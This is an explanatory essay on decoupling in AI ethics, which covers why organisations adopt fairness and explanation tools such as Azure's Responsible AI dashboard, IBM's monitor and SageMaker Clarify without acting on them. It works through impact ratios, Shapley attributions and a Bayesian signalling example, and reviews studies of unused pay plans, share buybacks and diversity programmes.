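# Decoupling in AI ethics: when fairness and explanation features change nothing, and how to detect it

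## What decoupling is, and what fairness and explanation features do

Decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations, means a lasting gap between a structure that an organisation has formally adopted and what the organisation does or achieves. For example, an employer buys software that scores and ranks job applications, and its recruiters interview the people near the top of the list. The licence includes a monthly fairness report comparing how often men and women reach the interview list. The employer mentions this report in its procurement file and on its careers page, but nobody in the personnel department ever opens it. The recruiters interview the same people they would have interviewed without the report.

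In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy or feature but does not carry it out or use it. This is the older of the two forms, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, trace it to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977).

Now suppose a new personnel manager reads every report. Whenever women fall behind, she sends the recruiters a reminder about unconscious bias, as company policy requires. But the recruiters see only the names at the top of the list, and the software still scores applications as before. The company follows its policy, and women reach the interview list no more often than they did. This is means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy or feature but the intended result does not follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between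 policy and practice had obscured this other gap, which they thought more common and more consequential. Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, uses both kinds of decoupling to explain why many organisations struggle to put their AI principles into effect.

The two forms call for different evidence. A log of who opened the report would show whether it went unread, but it would miss the diligent manager's problem because she opens every report. Detecting that problem requires counting the women on the interview list. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly urges researchers on corporate social responsibility to study how companies' activities affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

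Decoupling is also different from unfairness. If the unread report showed equal figures for men and women every month, it would still be decoupled, even though applicants would have no complaint. The definition requires a lasting gap, so an employer that bought the software three weeks ago and has not yet trained anyone to read the report does not meet it.

### What the large platforms bundle

A vendor can build ranking software of this kind on a general machine-learning platform, and the big platforms have included fairness and explanation tools for some years. These tools are bundled features, meaning they come as part of a larger AI product at no extra cost to the buyer, although running them may still take staff time and computing.

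Microsoft offers a broad set of fairness and explanation features in the Responsible AI dashboard of its Azure Machine Learning platform. Users can compare a model's predictions across groups defined by sex, race or age, see which inputs mattered most, find the people for whom the model errs most often, and look up the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. They can export the results as a PDF scorecard, which Microsoft suggests they attach to compliance reports or share with colleagues to "build trust and get their approval". The dashboard is a diagnostic tool, so users who want to reduce a disparity need separate software such as Fairlearn, an open-source package.

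IBM's *Fairness evaluations*, a documentation page from October 2024, describes a monitor that compares how often different groups receive a favourable outcome. It distinguishes "passive" debiasing, which reveals a bias, from "active" debiasing, which changes the model's behaviour in real time so that the bias does not affect the current decision. A buyer who sees only the word "debiasing" on a product sheet could easily confuse the two.

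Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Clarify, which computes bias measures and explanations for predictive models. Amazon launched it in 2020. Concern about bias in technology was high at the time, according to ITPro's *What is Amazon's anti-AI bias tool SageMaker Clarify?* Google's equivalent, Vertex Explainable AI, is described in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. It explains a prediction either by scoring the inputs or by retrieving similar examples, usually from the training data.

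Both of these are now being phased out. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for existing ones, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. It recommends that customers instead compute bias measures with general-purpose data libraries and explanations with SHAP, the open-source library that Clarify itself runs on. Amazon offers a managed evaluation service for generative models, but warns that it does not replace bias detection for predictive models, the kind that rank applicants or score loans. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It also points users to open-source libraries.

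The other two vendors have mostly rearranged their products. IBM says its older fairness product, Watson OpenScale, is now part of a package called watsonx.governance, though the company's *Watson OpenScale* page also lists it as a separate service. Microsoft changed less. In March 2025 a customer found that the explanation charts for automatically built models had gone blank. A company moderator replied in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had retired that tab after 18 months' notice and that users should move to the Responsible AI dashboard. As of December 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the dashboard carried no withdrawal notice.

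Neither Amazon nor Google gives a reason or usage figures in its withdrawal notice, so the withdrawals are not evidence that nobody used the tools. They do change how much work a fairness check takes. A new Amazon customer who wants one must write and maintain the code, so an outsider can reasonably infer more from the existence of that code than from a feature that came with the subscription.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

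The fairness report in the opening case would most likely give each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software puts 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women on the interview list, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8.

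Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so it passes. With 39 women on the list, the ratio would be 0.78, and the employer would have reason to investigate.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but it depends on several choices, including the comparison group and the sample size. The rule compares every group with the most selected one, whereas IBM has users name the reference group. If 50% of women and 40% of men were selected, and the user had left men as the reference, IBM's formula would return 1.25 for women. The impact ratio that matters under the rule would be 0.8, for men. In small samples, one person can change the ratio substantially. If five of ten men and four of ten women are selected, the ratio is also 0.8, but selecting one fewer woman lowers it to 0.6. IBM therefore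 makes users set a minimum number of cases before the monitor runs.

A ratio also does not show the size of the gap. In IBM's worked example, a credit model approves 80% of one group and 100% of another. The ratio is again 0.8, but the gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 10 between the men and women on the interview list.

Neither figure accounts for how well qualified the applicants were. IBM's monitor includes measures that come closer to doing so, such as the difference between groups in the share of good candidates the model rejects. But to compute that, an employer has to know which rejected candidates were good, and it seldom finds out how people it never hired would have performed. Selection rates require only a count of who applied and who got through, which partly explains their popularity.

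The legal basis for the 0.8 threshold has weakened in 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* traces the threshold to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the Office of Personnel Management, then removed references to them from federal hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, has also sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January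 2027, though the commission had not issued one when the article appeared. NT Lakis judged that the practical effect on private employers would be limited.

The 0.8 figure is still used outside those guidelines. IBM's documentation gives it as the lower bound for its impact score. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

### Feature attribution

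Explanation tools answer a different question: why did the model give this person this score? The usual answer is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to a model's output. ("Feature" here means an input to the model, such as income, and has nothing to do with product features.)

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on income, existing debt and length of credit history. The lender uses a typical applicant, who scores 60, as the baseline. Another applicant, with a low income, heavy debt and a long credit history, scores 25. Feature attribution divides the 35-point shortfall among the three inputs.

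To do so, one starts from the typical applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values. The low income alone lowers the score from 60 to 50, and the heavy debt alone lowers it from 60 to 40. Together they lower it to 20, ten points below the 30 expected from adding their separate effects, because this model penalises debt more when income is low. The long history adds 5 points in every case.

Income accounts for 10 points of the shortfall if it is swapped in before debt, and 20 points if it is swapped in afterwards. The standard solution is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every possible order. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. Income comes before debt in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so it receives −15. Debt's effect is −20 or −30 depending on the order, so it receives −25. History receives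 +5. The three values add up to −35, the change from 60 to 25.

Anyone can do this by hand with three inputs, but twenty inputs produce over a million combinations to score. Google Cloud therefore offers a method that estimates the values from a sample.

The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the lender had compared this applicant with someone who had the same heavy debt and would score 40, the attribution would be zero for debt and −20 for income. The applicant and the score are the same, but the main reason given for the low score has changed. According to AWS's *Model Explainability*, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and the baseline represents that alternative.

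An attribution can also differ from how much the score would change if the input changed. Debt received −25, but lowering the applicant's debt to the typical level would raise the score by 30, from 25 to 55. Attributions don't establish facts about the world either. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* cautions that they only reveal patterns the model found in its data, and that one attribution may not reflect how the model behaves overall. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a counterfactual, which the "smallest change" tool in Microsoft's dashboard provides. In Microsoft's example, a borrower called Taylor would have got the loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards open.

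Attributions are also a poor substitute for selection rates, because a model can disadvantage young applicants without ever receiving their ages. IBM gives the example of a model that receives a person's profession, where "student" often implies a younger applicant. The attribution would list profession but not age.

### The four links between a feature and an outcome

A fairness or explanation feature makes a difference to an applicant only if the organisation installs it and runs it, someone acts on the result, and decisions change.

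Bundling fairness and explanation features into a platform removes the need to install them, but little of the other work. According to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, Clarify computes nothing until a customer configures a job for it. IBM's users must first log the model's data, then specify which outcomes count as favourable, which attributes to monitor and which group to use as the reference. In Azure, someone has to generate a dashboard for each model, and anyone who wants to see it has to find the model in a registry and open the right tab, according to Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*. These steps aren't difficult, but the model makes its predictions whether or not anyone completes them.

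In the opening case, the report ran automatically every month, and the chain broke at the third link. To fix it, someone would have had to read the report and then ask the vendor for a different model, change the interview cut-off, or stop using the software. IBM's active debiasing is the exception, because the software makes the correction itself once someone turns the feature on.

Whether the fourth link holds can depend on which decision is meant. Suppose the vendor adjusts the model and 48 women in 100 now reach the interview list, up from 40. If recruiters only ever hire from the top ten names, and those names are the same as before, the interview list has changed but the hiring has not. Unchanged decisions count against a feature only where its results gave a reason to change them. An employer that reads a report showing equal selection rates month after month and changes nothing is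 using it properly. With explanation features, a lender may want attributions only to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. In that case the test is whether applicants learn the reason, and the lending decisions may stay as they are.

A break at the second or third link is usually policy-practice decoupling, and a break at the fourth is means-ends decoupling, but the boundary depends on what policy the organisation adopted. If the employer's policy was to monitor its hiring for bias, leaving the report unread is a failure to carry out the policy. If the policy was only to produce a report each month, the employer complies in full, but the report does not lead to fair hiring. Company policies are often vague enough to allow either reading. It makes sense to classify the break by the purpose the organisation gave when it adopted the feature, since otherwise a company could avoid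 being charged with ignoring its policy by writing a less demanding one.

The same links apply where there is no software to install. An ethics function is any team, review process or product feature whose stated purpose is to make AI fairer, more explainable or safer. A company can appoint a review board (installed) that meets and examines products (run). If the board objects, a product manager may rework the product (acted on), and the released version may treat people differently from the version the board reviewed (decisions changed). A board that has not met since its members were announced has no more effect on decisions than the unopened report.

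## Why organisations adopt structures they do not use

Although nobody reads its fairness report, the employer in the opening case benefits from being able to point to it when an applicant, a director or a judge asks how the employer prevents discrimination. Meyer and Rowan (1977) built a general theory of organisations on such benefits in *Institutionalized Organizations*.

Before Meyer and Rowan, most sociologists drew on Max Weber and explained bureaucracy by its usefulness. As markets and states grew, work became harder to coordinate, and organisations with departments, written rules and reporting lines coordinated it better. That explanation assumes that people follow the rules. But researchers who studied organisations from the inside kept finding that staff broke rules, that managers failed to carry out decisions, and that inspections were too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan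 therefore looked for a reason why an organisation would have a formal structure even if nobody used it.

### From outside expectations to separation

Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion supply ready-made ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. They call these ideas rationalised myths. The ideas are rationalised because people treat a social purpose as a technical problem with a prescribed solution, and they are myths because people take the solution for granted without checking whether it works in the particular organisation. A myth in this sense can be true. Bias monitoring seems to fit the description, with fair hiring as the social purpose and a tool that measures selection rates as the prescribed solution.

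An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy: outsiders and staff accept it as proper and are slow to question its conduct. Without the structure, it risks looking negligent. A building needs No Smoking signs for this reason, whether or not anyone enforces them. Companies also commission econometric analyses that nobody may read or believe, because investors have more trust in a plan that includes one. If the plan fails, the managers can still show that they decided prudently. An employer could likewise use an unread fairness report to reassure people beforehand and to defend itself afterwards. Meyer and Rowan also mention hiring, where applicants and government agencies tend to trust an organisation that has an equal opportunity programme or uses personality tests.

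The structure can conflict with daily work. A bus company has to run the routes required of it even when few passengers want them. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. Different outsiders may also expect incompatible things. For the recruiters in the opening case, acting on the fairness report might mean reopening an interview list a week before the interviews.

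Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organisation could respond when the structure it is expected to adopt doesn't fit its work, and thought each only partly successful. It can refuse the structure, but then it loses the support that came with it. It can follow the rules rigidly and shut out the outside world, until people notice that it can no longer deal with that world. It can admit that the structure doesn't fit the work, but this destroys the approval it wanted. Or it can promise reform, but then it admits that the present structure is inadequate.

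The more stable solution is to keep the structure and let the work go on separately. Managers delegate the work to professionals and stop checking it. They state goals as activities, so hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and they avoid collecting figures that would reveal poor results. An AI policy would also state a goal as an activity if it committed a company to "monitor fairness" without setting a threshold at which anyone has to act.

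A "logic of confidence and good faith" sustains this arrangement. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs and don't look closely. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since the good faith is often sincere and committed staff do a lot of informal work to keep things running. But inspections imply doubt and may uncover a gap between structure and practice, so organisations keep them rare or turn them into ceremonies. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is more predictable for them than checking.

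Organisations are more likely to separate their formal structures from their actual work when outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car more easily than anyone can show that a high school graduate was poorly taught. Fair hiring is closer to schooling, because a disparity shows up only across many decisions and a rejected applicant sees just one.

The 1977 paper offers illustrations but no data of its own, and its central term, "institutionalised", is problematic. Tolbert and Zucker (1994) pointed out in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* that people are supposed to take an institutionalised structure for granted as effective and necessary. People who believed that about a fairness report would read it. If they privately doubt it and keep it for show, it isn't institutionalised in that sense. Its adoption looks more like ordinary bargaining, in which a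 company gives powerful outsiders what they ask for in return for resources. Tolbert and Zucker thought resource dependence theory already explained such bargains.

This distinction matters because the two kinds of employer should react differently when told that nobody opens the report. One that believed in it has a reason to start reading it, while one that kept it for show has a reason to change the subject. Until then, both leave the report unopened. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found a similar mixture in a study of 17 multinational corporations based on 359 interviews. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without being planned. A usage log can therefore show that a gap exists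 without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

### Why organisations copy each other

Meyer and Rowan explain why one employer might adopt a structure it doesn't need. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (2000, first published 1983) asked why organisations in the same field come to look alike, a process they called isomorphism. They proposed three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, such as a state that can impose penalties or a large customer that demands a certificate from its suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and carry them from employer to employer.

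All three could apply to fairness tools. A public agency might require one in a tender, a bank might copy a bigger bank, and a newly hired data scientist might regard a bias check as part of competent work. DiMaggio and Powell also hypothesised about how dependence on others for resources, ambiguous goals and uncertain technology affect the process. Fairness is an ambiguous goal, as the choice among bias measures in IBM's monitor suggests.

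There is less evidence that organisations converge than the fame of the idea suggests. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, most researchers assumed convergence and studied how particular practices spread. Those who measured it got different results depending on what they counted. One team found a high degree of isomorphism among British public organisations when they counted compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they counted convergence on a common practice. In American schools, administrative structures were more alike at the higher levels, further from the teaching. This is roughly what one would expect if organisations copied structures without changing the work, although neither study was designed to detect decoupling.

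None of these writers had bundled features in mind. When a cloud platform adds a fairness report, every customer acquires it at once, including those who felt no pressure from anybody. The pressures may have acted only on the vendor. It makes more sense to date a buyer's own adoption from when it first chooses to do something with the feature, such as naming it in a policy or showing it to a regulator.

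Companies under pressure can also respond in ways other than copying. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) sets out five responses, from the most compliant to the most resistant: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Faced with a demand for bias monitoring, an employer could monitor all its hiring, negotiate to monitor only some jobs, install a tool and ignore its output, refuse openly, or lobby for a definition of monitoring that it already meets. Decoupling is a form of avoidance. Oliver expected organisations to comply when they had much to gain and depended on the people making the demand, and to resist when several groups made conflicting demands.

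Manipulation can hide decoupling, because an organisation that helps to write a weak standard can then comply with it fully. Meyer and Rowan had already noted that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman has argued that American employment law came to absorb structures that employers devised.

### What happens when outsiders start checking

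Meyer and Rowan were mostly describing organisations whose funders and overseers left them alone. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency push such organisations to carry out their policies, but not necessarily to achieve anything by doing so.

An employer that expects an auditor to ask for the access log will make sure that somebody opens the report, which closes the gap between policy and practice. The auditor will find it much harder to tell whether hiring has become fairer. Suppose the impact ratio for women rises from 0.80 to 0.86 after a year in which the personnel manager read every report. Her reminders to recruiters may have helped, but the vendor may also have retrained the model, or the employer may have advertised in different places. Nobody can separate these causes without a comparison,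 so the auditor is likely to rely on things that are easy to count, such as reports opened and staff trained.

Bromley and Powell expected this to cause lasting problems where the link between an activity and its result is unclear. Organisations add internal structures to monitor the activity, reform those structures continually, and often divert resources from their main goals. The employer might appoint a fairness officer, set up a committee to review the officer's reports, and then commission a new reporting template every year. Its spending on fairness would rise each time, but the interview list could stay the same.

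A log of who opened the report can help detect decoupling as long as nobody expects an outsider to look at it. Once employers know that auditors read the log, someone will open the report whether or not the company takes it seriously.

### Public promises that bind

Meyer and Rowan treated decoupling as something an organisation could keep up indefinitely, but several later researchers doubt this. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that it is not necessarily bad for a company's statements about corporate social responsibility (CSR) to run ahead of its conduct, because the discrepancy can stimulate improvement. An executive made a similar point to the researcher Lisa Koep, who interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, telling her that public statements work as a "commitment device" (*Tweet this*, Emerald Publishing).

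In the most detailed case study, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) followed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for limiting the social and environmental harm from large projects that banks finance. For *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, they interviewed bankers, campaigners and consultants and analysed public documents from 2003 to 2010.

Signing the principles took little effort, and one campaigner complained that a press release was enough. Interviewees described banks that invented lower risk categories to escape the strictest requirements, or relabelled a project loan as corporate finance so that the principles no longer applied. One signatory was surprised to hear that it had to train its project finance staff about the environment. In the earlier documents, the banks mainly wrote about how many of them had signed and why signing was good business.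 After 2006 they wrote more about implementation, public reporting and plans to extend the principles to other lending, which campaigners had been pressing for.

A bank that has publicly claimed a principle finds it hard to reject a demand to honour it, which Haack and his co-authors call moral entrapment. A series of small concessions then turns into what they call creeping commitment. Their interviewees also described a second route to commitment, through staff. Banks that signed the principles needed people to handle them, and some of these people became internal campaigners who worked with outside organisations against resistance from colleagues.

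How much does this prove? Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of decoupling, or of changes in it, at any individual bank. What they recorded was a change in what banks said. A promise to do better is also one of the four partial solutions in Meyer and Rowan's list, so the change from boasting to promising is compatible with either theory. I would have been more convinced

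 by lending records from before and after signing. The best evidence in the study comes from banks that had not signed. Their representatives said repeatedly that they stayed out because the principles "may get out of control", a strange worry to have about a promise that commits nobody to anything. A campaigning group raised a different doubt about one signatory, which had financed 20 projects and turned down 66. Nobody knew whether those decisions had improved anything on the ground, so even a bank that kept its promise might have moved from one kind of decoupling to the other.

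The original proponents later became more cautious. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen drew on the philosophy of language to separate making a promise from what follows it. A company makes a promise by announcing it under the right circumstances. What happens next depends on how employees, campaigners and others respond. The company can't plan their response, which may be hostile. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how managers who keep persuading themselves can cause their staff to disengage. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, which left the company open to charges of hypocrisy when it fell short.

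### Staff who make the structure real

An organisation can also start using a formal structure because someone inside decides to enforce it. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, studied an urban elementary school in the United States where teachers had long run their classrooms as they saw fit, despite an official commitment to accountability. A new principal began to monitor the teachers and hold them to that commitment. Hallett calls this recoupling, the process by which a structure that was only formal begins to govern practice. It caused turmoil because the teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and many turned against the principal.

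Authority alone doesn't guarantee that a policy changes everyday practice. Duncan and Everitt (2022) studied principals who had to evaluate teachers under a state mandate. To spare the teachers stress, the principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal evaluation, and sometimes helped them do it. These lessons matched district policy but differed from the teachers' everyday practice. An inspector who came only by appointment would have seen teachers following the policy. Similarly, a company could run a fairness tool properly only in the month of its audit, so a sound test of whether the tool is used needs evidence from months when the company expected no audit.

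Bundling makes recoupling less likely, whether through public promises or through staff responsible for keeping them. A bank that signed the Equator Principles announced it and needed someone to handle compliance, whereas a company that receives a fairness report with its software has promised nothing and may have hired nobody. There is much more reason to expect the company to use the report if it later advertises it or gives an employee the power to stop a launch over it.

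### What having a feature tells an observer

Suppose an investor wants to know which of 100 companies would act on a bad fairness result. Call those companies serious, and suppose that 30 of them are. The investor can see only whether each company has a fairness feature. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a company with the feature is serious:

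$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

Here $S$ means that the company is serious and $F$ that it has the feature. If the feature comes free with a popular platform, and 95% of serious companies and 95% of the others have it, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.95} = 0.30$$

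The investor's estimate stays at 30% because serious companies and the others adopt the feature at the same rate. It would also stay at 30% if both groups adopted at 10%. But when 95% of all companies have the feature, the two rates can't differ by much. Even if all 30 serious companies had it, along with 65 of the other 70, the estimate would rise only to 30/95, or about 32%.

Now suppose the feature takes money and effort, so that 90% of serious companies adopt it and only 30% of the others do. That makes 27 serious adopters and 21 others, and the estimate rises to 27/48, or about 56%. A missing feature also becomes informative, because only 3 of the 52 companies without it, about 6%, are serious.

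The example also shows why the date of adoption might matter. If a platform then gives the feature to those 52 companies, 6% of the newcomers are serious, compared with 56% of the early adopters. An investor who can't tell the two groups apart is back to a 30% chance that any given adopter is serious.

The cost of a structure helps an investor identify serious companies only if they are more willing than others to pay it. A rich company might buy an expensive tool for the publicity, and if enough of them did so, the investor would learn little from the price. The calculation also assumes that a company's seriousness doesn't change. If Haack and his co-authors are right, adopting a structure can make some companies serious later, and the investor would have to raise the 30% for companies that adopted it long enough ago.

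### Predictions for bundled features

The theories lead to six predictions about fairness and explanation features that come with AI products. Symbolic adoption here means adoption that brings approval from outsiders without a matching change in practice.

1. **Nearly every buyer of a major platform will have the features, and few will use them.** This follows from bundling and from Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy, but it is weak evidence for decoupling by itself. Staff may leave a tool unused because they lack the time or skill to configure it.

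2. **Companies will use a feature less where acting on its results would delay a launch or make the model less accurate.** This is a better test, because it separates decoupling from mere difficulty. If two tools take the same effort to run, and staff neglect mainly the one whose results would be expensive to act on, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

3. **Use will be greater where outsiders check and where the responsible staff have authority.** Bromley and Powell supply the reason for the first condition and Hallett for the second. An employee who can block a release should make more difference than one who can only write a memo about it. Use that rises for an inspection and falls again afterwards would count as a performance of the kind that Duncan and Everitt observed.

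4. **Late adopters will be more symbolic than early ones.** Researchers have looked for this pattern in other corporate practices, including pay plans. With bundled features, the relevant date is when the buyer first chose to run or publicise the feature, since the vendor decided when it arrived.

5. **Auditors paid by the companies they audit will report favourable results more often than independent auditors examining the same systems.** Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that a decoupled organisation has to avoid scrutiny or at least control it, and choosing the auditor is one way to control it. The comparison has to involve the same systems, because a company with a fair system may also be readier to commission an audit.

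6. **Where outsiders check only activity, companies will run the features and outcomes will stay the same.** Reports opened and reviews completed should rise after such a rule takes effect, while selection rates and individual decisions barely move. If outcomes improved as well, and the improvement was larger than at similar companies outside the rule, Bromley and Powell's prediction would have failed in that case.

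## Company records on pay plans, share buybacks and diversity programmes

Researchers can test some of these predictions with records that companies keep for other reasons. They find the date a company adopted a structure, choose a behaviour that the structure should change, and track that behaviour in the records. Some structures require more data than others. When a company announces that it will buy back a million of its own shares, researchers only need to count the shares it buys afterwards, and a low count may be a sign of policy-practice decoupling. When a company sets up a committee to bring more women into management, researchers need to know how the number of women managers changed and roughly what happened at companies without a committee. With those comparisons, they can also look for means-ends decoupling.

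### Pay plans that granted nothing

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to align chief executives' pay with shareholders' interests. A company reserves shares under such a plan and then grants them to its executives. It reports the grants in its proxy statements, the documents it sends to shareholders before a vote, so an outsider can check whether it used the plan.

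*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) covers 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and reports that a substantial number adopted such plans but made little or no use of them. A later study of share buybacks, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001), reports that companies granted no shares under 54% of the plans. Non-use was most common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans as intended, while later ones seemed to want the legitimacy of having one. The prediction about late adopters of AI features draws on this result.

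A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for these unused plans, because a company that can draft an incentive plan can also grant shares under it. Executives had a motive to leave the plans unused, since a working plan would have made their pay riskier. But the 54% figure covers only what companies did under the plan, and a company could have tied pay to performance in some other way. Similarly, a company that ignores its bundled fairness report may run a better check in its own code.

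*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, even if they never implemented them. Symbolic adoption also deterred other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's hold over the board. An unused structure can therefore do harm by reducing the pressure on a company to do something more effective. If the same holds for AI, an employer with a fairness report that nobody reads might find it easier to put off an independent audit.

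Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors didn't see through this because even those who suspected a plan was empty had to guess whether others would be as sceptical, and past reactions had been favourable. Finance research of the period did not consider decoupling either, so few people had a reason to check.

### Share buybacks

A buyback programme is a written policy, approved by the board, to repurchase a stated number of the company's own shares. Investors usually welcome one because it gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The programme sets no dates for the purchases, and the company may end up buying very little.

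Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. After adopting a programme, companies bought an average of 9% a year of the shares available for purchase under it.

They expected powerful chief executives to buy back less stock, since unspent cash gave those executives more freedom. Their index of power combined the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the portion of the board that had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. A one-point rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with purchases 0.4 percentage points lower each year, a small effect on an average of 9%.

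Connections to other companies mattered more. Directors often sit on several boards, and a director who has watched one company leave its programme unused may bring the idea to another. A company connected to others that had bought back nothing purchased about 2 percentage points less a year than one connected to companies that had completed their buybacks. The gap grew to about 3.5 points when the chief executive scored one point higher on the power index. Companies connected to others with unused pay plans also bought back fewer shares, so directors may have learned the general technique of adopting a policy and not using it.

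A company's own history had a weaker effect. Companies that had left an earlier pay plan unused bought back about 1 percentage point less a year. An earlier unused buyback had an effect of similar size, but it was statistically unclear in most versions of the analysis, except where the chief executive was powerful.

A company may have a legitimate reason for not completing an announced buyback, such as a rise in the share price or a need for cash. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, company size and stock returns, and argued that surprises such as a lawsuit or a price war were unlikely to occur more often where chief executives were powerful. They also corrected for selection by first estimating which companies would adopt a programme at all. The results about board connections are harder to interpret, because companies that share directors may be alike in ways that none of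 these controls capture. The statistical tests were also lenient, because they were one-tailed and so made it easier for effects in the predicted direction to reach significance.

Companies with more of their stock held by pension funds, banks and other institutions carried out less of their planned buybacks, although this relationship weakened in the fuller versions of the model. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that attentive outsiders keep companies honest. Westphal and Zajac suspect that these investors cared about the formal signs of good governance and found it hard to sell their large holdings. Even sophisticated outsiders may not help if they only check whether a policy exists.

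### Diversity programmes in 708 workplaces

Diversity programmes are a closer parallel to fairness tools, because employers adopt both to change who gets selected. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined two sources of data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Annual reports to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gave the race and sex of each workplace's managers. Personnel managers told interviewers when their workplace had adopted or dropped each of seven programmes. The typical workplace supplied 25 years of data.

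Their analysis used fixed effects, which compare each workplace with its own average over time. For example, women might hold 30% of management posts at one workplace before it sets up a diversity committee and 33% afterwards. At another workplace, which never has a committee, their share might rise from 10% to 12% over the same period. The two workplaces end up 21 percentage points apart, but they were already 20 points apart before the committee existed. Fixed effects for workplaces remove such stable differences, leaving the first workplace's rise of 3 points. Fixed effects for years remove changes that happen everywhere, here the 2-point rise seen without a committee. The committee might explain the remaining 1 point. The actual model also adjusted for company size, the local labour force, lawsuits and many other factors.

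The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group while a programme was in place. A dash means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
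| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity ratings of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The top three rows list the programmes that make someone responsible for results. In an affirmative action plan, for example, an employer reviews its workforce and sets goals each year, usually with a named official in charge. Kalev and colleagues contrast these programmes with training and ratings, which are meant to change how individual managers think, and with networking and mentoring, which are meant to connect people who lack contacts.

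The poor result for training looks like means-ends decoupling. The training did take place. Live instructors taught 98% of programmes, 70% of workplaces that trained managers made it compulsory, and the researchers stopped counting a programme after three years without a session. Managers attended, but the make-up of management hardly changed, except that black women became less well represented.

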